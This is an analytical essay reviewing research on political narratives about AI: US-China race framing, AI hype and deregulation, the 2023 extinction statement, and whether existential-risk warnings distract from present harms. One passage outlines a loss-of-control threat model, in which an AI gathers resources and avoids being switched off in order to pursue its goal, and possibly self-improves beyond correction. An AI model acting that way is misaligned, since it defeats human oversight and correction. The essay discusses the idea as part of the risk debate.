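Official documents show a similar pattern. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, analysed 81 American, Chinese and EU documents from 2016 to mid-2023. The documents present the US as a leader under challenge, China as a country that will become an AI superpower by 2030, and the EU as one leader among several, with trustworthy AI as its trademark. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues conclude that there are several contests, over hardware, talent and standards, rather than a single race, and that some leave room for cooperation.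 The Chinese documents mostly describe opportunity, while the doubts about chips and basic research come from the interviews.

These documents date from before or during the interviews, so they cannot show whether the pattern lasted. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Zhang (2026) compared policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and still found three distinct approaches. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US treats it as a system to optimise, and China treats it as infrastructure for the state to govern.

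The American vision has since become official policy in almost the same words. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in 2025, opens by saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. This helps fill a gap in the study, which included no American officials and relied on what others said about them. Europe may be moving in the same direction. Richter mentions the EU's AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to keep European industry and science "at the forefront of AI", a goal that emphasizes competition more than regulation.

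Not everyone agrees that China is in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one of his co-authors points out that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. This role for AI is close to the "all-purpose solution" that Zeng's interviewees described.

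Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "race". Chinese experts described competition for technical and economic standing, but nothing in their published quotations suggests a race to build superintelligence. Richter and colleagues do not distinguish these two meanings, so their finding of a shared race could easily mislead a reader who has the American one in mind.

It is also unclear which country first emphasized innovation and competition. Richter writes that German and Chinese stakeholders later took up this emphasis from the Americans, but interviews from a two-year period cannot establish that order. Transformer traces American fears back to a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

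### Who gains from the fear of falling behind

Richter and colleagues argue that the AI race benefits industry in particular, because companies can use it to obtain resources and favourable rules. The interviews suggest that advocates describe AI in terms of growth because policymakers often don't understand the technology, but economics is "a familiar vocabulary" to them. Advocates also say that a rival country will get that growth if the US slows down, which makes public funding seem prudent and regulation seem helpful to China.

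Plenty of evidence shows that people make this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been active in American AI policy.

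But the same fear can hurt companies. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China to keep the US ahead, and the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the controls, arguing that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The fear can justify both restricting and allowing exports, so it doesn't determine policy by itself. It probably helps whichever companies have the best access to the government in power.

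More regulation can also favour some companies. A German interviewee said that larger companies supported regulation to their own advantage because "they also have the money to say yes". Smaller competitors may find the same requirements much harder to afford.

### Were the Chinese experts too pessimistic?

Richter interviewed American experts in two rounds, one before ChatGPT came out and one after, and the article does not separate the two. Zeng did all the Chinese interviews in 2023, when the experts had just seen a foreign company take the lead. This difference in timing could explain part of the apparent contrast between confident American experts and anxious Chinese ones.

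Their doubts about whether China could produce a comparable model have not held up. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a widely watched text ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline exaggerates slightly, because Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June. As recently as April, the US government's testing centre had put another Chinese company, DeepSeek, about eight months behind the leading American systems. The German broadcaster DW estimates that China is still a few months behind.

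The interviewees' worry about chips has proved more accurate, though only in part. They feared that a shortage would keep Chinese companies from catching up. The companies have nearly caught up, but the shortage still affects what they build. DW reports that American export curbs led them to concentrate on open models built on "good enough" technology.

It is harder to say whether the experts were wrong about basic research. One had argued that real breakthroughs come from small, innovative teams and that Chinese government support favours large companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot are young companies, so he may have been right about where progress comes from but too pessimistic about China's chances of making it. Matching an American model within months is impressive engineering, but it is not quite the long-term foundational work that his colleagues said was missing.

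## What does the work say about AI's promises and about existential risk?

Richter criticizes the promises companies make about AI in some detail, but writes very little about the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. The criticism comes from the 2023 chapter, in which Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer say that companies present AI as the inevitable answer to society's main problems in order to secure deregulation, and warn that this picture can hide political choices.

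### AI as a technological fix

The chapter calls this danger "de-politicization", meaning that a question people could argue and vote about starts to look like a technical one. Suppose a school system has too few teachers, and parents, unions and ministers disagree about pay, class sizes and taxes. If a company persuades them that AI tutors will make up for the shortage, they will argue instead about which product to buy and how soon, and a rule that delays the product will seem to deprive children of help. This example is not from the chapter, though the chapter does mention belief in an AI-driven revolution in education. The general argument comes from Bareis and Katzenbach, who wrote that stories about AI raise hopes of "a comforting technological fix to structural societal problems".

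The chapter reviews other people's research, so its case depends on the quality of the studies it cites. It relies on Elish and boyd (2018) for the claim that AI's promises are exaggerated. They hold the business community responsible for a vision that stresses AI's potential and obscures what its methods can do. Governments contribute too, since Ossewaarde and Gülenç (2020) found that Western European policy texts present AI as "a salvific force". The evidence on motive is weaker. Reports on lobbying show that companies wanted research money and lenient rules, but not that they chose the language of inevitability to get them, and many executives probably believe what they say.

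The link between AI's promises and deregulation is more direct in texts that contain both. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts about AI, most from the year after ChatGPT's release. In one, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that AI will "save the world" and that big AI companies should be free to build it "as fast and aggressively as they can".

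Grammar can also make AI progress seem inevitable. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI recalls how the Turing test, a famous test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, "went whooshing by". People felt far from the milestone, then close to it, and then "all of a sudden we were on the other side". Because this wording presents the progress as something that just happened, a reader could forget that OpenAI did much of the work behind it.

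None of this shows that the promises are false. An AI tutor could enrich its maker and still teach children well. The criticism is strongest when it allows for that, because even when a product works, questions remain about who gets it, who pays for it, and what happens to the teachers.

### What the chapter and the interviews say about fear

The chapter does not analyze extinction or people losing control of AI. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is one of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but only on the history of hype cycles in AI research. The most recent works it cites date from 2022, before the public warnings of 2023, which partly explains the gap.

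Richter and her co-authors discuss fear of AI using opinion surveys and popular culture. A survey in eight countries found widespread worry about jobs and privacy, and American respondents in a 2019 study expected more harm than good from AI. Richter and her co-authors suggest that people may base their picture of AI less on facts than on popular culture, which tends to portray AI as frightening in the West and robots as friendlier in East Asia. This might explain why one public is more nervous than another, but it doesn't show whether the nervousness is justified, since someone who fears AI because of a film could still be right.

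The 2025 interviews address the subject more directly. Richter and colleagues begin their article by saying that utopian and dystopian visions regularly dominate the public debate. American interviewees who called AI a tool warned against both extremes and wanted "a voice of reason" to counter fear-mongering and hype. No published quotation mentions extinction, and the German complaint about *Terminator* is about as close as the article gets. The experts rejected a style of talking about AI, and Richter and colleagues don't report asking them how likely a catastrophe is.

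In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a study by other researchers, interviewees also disliked polarised stories about AI. One humanities scholar said that the vivid thought experiments of writers such as Bostrom are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make the dangers they describe the greatest risk. That is fair, but a risk that has been described vividly can still be large.

Experts' impatience with doomsday talk is also weak evidence about the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with basic AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because reading about AI safety makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read about it.

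Richter herself gives no view on how large the risk of extinction is in the chapter, the article or the dissertation's conclusion. She focuses there on who benefits from AI and who carries the burden.

### The extinction statement of 2023

Her method can still be used to analyse warnings of extinction, because its definition of an imaginary includes undesirable futures. A good example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richter's team has not coded the statement, so the following analysis applies their six codes independently.

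| Code | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proponent | The Center for AI Safety, with signatories from industry, universities and politics |
| Type of AI | "AI", with no further description |
| Vision | Human extinction, with no account of how it would happen |
| Desirability | Undesirable |
| Place and time | The whole world; no date |
| Implications | Reducing the risk should be a priority; no law, measure or responsible body |

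Half of the entries are nearly empty, probably so that people who disagree about when dangerous AI might arrive, or about whether to license it, slow it down or ban it, could all sign the statement. The forum post that announced it, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expresses the hope of bringing the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. This was an open attempt to set an agenda, much like those Richter studies in companies.

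Garibay-Petersen and her co-authors object to the statement's reference to a common danger. They argue that talk of "humanity" hides how unequally AI affects different groups, and so makes it harder for the worst affected to organise. The objection works well for job losses and biased decisions but less well for extinction, which would spare nobody, although the burden of preventing it could still fall very unevenly.

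Whether the statement expresses a shared vision depends on how much agreement that requires. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement's exact wording. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, about 40% did. But people can agree with a statement without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, concludes that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

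The first code, the proponent, is the most useful. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could gain from seeming both powerful and responsible. They also included the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the climate scientist Alan Robock, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who has written about several kinds of AI risk. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader of Meta had signed. A wish to sell AI might explain why some people signed, but it seems unlikely to explain why a climate scientist did.

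### Does it matter who profits from a warning?

Bourne (2024), who studies public relations, gives the harshest reading of the statement in *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism*. She calls it "doomsday hype", along with a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, that called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. She notes that venture capital for AI fell steeply in early 2023, before the two texts appeared, and that the companies in the NASDAQ 100 gained more than $4 trillion in value afterwards. In her view, fear attracted investors just as excitement had, and helped the industry gain influence over governments.

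The sequence of events is poor evidence for this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the concern. Bourne attributes the texts to "the tech industry", although two non-profits published them. She also quotes a market analyst who said that investors afraid of AI taking over should protect themselves by "owning the damn robots". That advice makes sense for someone who expects to lose a job to a machine, but not for someone worried about extinction, since shares would not protect them from it.

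Even if she is right about the motives, they give no reason to think the danger is smaller. If a chief executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger. Lowering it requires an argument about the technology, or testimony from people who would have spoken up if they had seen a danger. When the person giving a warning gains from it, it makes sense to look for other witnesses, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

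Companies can also have an interest in playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually did so, and they cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculative. If selling AI is a reason to discount Sam Altman's warnings, it is also a reason to discount Clegg's dismissal. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk has an interest too, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the paper's arguments without trusting him.

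Motives are harder to identify in a more recent case. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The warning advertises how powerful the company's systems are, but mandatory rules would also constrain OpenAI, though perhaps less than its smaller competitors. Pachocki may be motivated by both commercial interest and sincere concern, and neither motive determines whether he is right.

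### Hammers and agents

The view that AI is just a tool deserves the same scrutiny. It is an imaginary by the project's definition, since it describes a desirable future in which people stay in charge and has practical implications, such as public education and separate rules for separate uses. Companies also have an interest in promoting it, because calling a product a "tool" reassures customers who fear for their jobs and makes it easier to blame the user when something goes wrong. The 2023 chapter listed AI "as a tool or technological solution for human bias" among the dominant imaginaries that critics were challenging. Two years later, Richter and colleagues presented the tool view as a counter-imaginary. The two views may differ in substance, but people can call AI a tool either to sell it or to criticize how it is sold.

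The interviewees described AI as a tool to make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is about what AI can do. The American expert who compared it to a hammer said "AI will do nothing", and a German interviewee called it a smart tool that is "not yet a replacement for humans". The second is about who is responsible for AI, as in the demand that a human make the final decision.

The claim about capability is now outdated, and the German wording, "not yet", was more careful. AI now does things no hammer can. Developers build agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, and OpenAI uses AI to speed up its own research, as Kahn reported.

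Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argued in 2025 that talk of AI agency overstated the technology. But some of their evidence concerned GPT-4, a model from 2023, which did much worse on programming problems published after its training. Their point about responsibility doesn't depend on that evidence. They quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli on a woman who loses out on a job because a "sexist" AI system rejects her résumé. However capable the system is, she is subject to the power of the people who wrote its code and those who decided to use it.

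So the claim about responsibility holds only as a statement of what should happen. A manager who approves the work of a hundred agents without having time to read it makes the final decision in name only. The manager is still to blame for a disaster, but that does little for the people harmed.

This is also why the tool view doesn't answer the worry about losing control, which Swoboda and colleagues set out in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. If such a system also became much more intelligent than people, perhaps by improving itself, they might be unable to correct it. Each step is open to dispute, but replying that a human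 must be in charge restates the aim without showing how to achieve it.

Swoboda and colleagues describe a second route to catastrophe, in which AI is only a tool that people use to make weapons. In one experiment, researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known ones.

A defender of the tool view could say that both routes result from human failings, such as malice in one and carelessness in the other. Swoboda and colleagues consider a similar argument and reply that if every possible disaster counts as human failure, the claim becomes true but uninformative. People would still have to study the disasters to learn which failings to prevent.

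### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics object to warnings of extinction more because they distract from other problems than because they are false. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Bourne similarly argues that hype draws attention, policy support and money away from socially useful technology and from work that exposes AI's harms.

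Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments ran in February 2024 (3,000 Americans), May (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) and June (4,800 Americans). Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

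The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

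In one contrary result, from the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The result just missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

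Some people on the safety side have claimed more than that. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, states that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But participants can rate every risk highly, while parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. A survey article, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to years of coverage.

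Swoboda and colleagues looked at institutions instead. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The authors also cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. These examples are enough to reject the idea that politicians stopped caring about present harms, but they can't show what politicians would have done without warnings about existential risk. The authors also concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

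Safety advocates also deny that they want a choice between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. The Center for AI Safety's press release says it is "crucial" to address the harm AI is already causing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues in its title that a large enough possible disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That is a reason to devote some resources to preventing extinction, but it doesn't establish how much. A better test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms would compare what legislatures debated and what foundations funded before and after the spring of 2023, and check whether work on present harms lost attention or funding where the warnings were most prominent.
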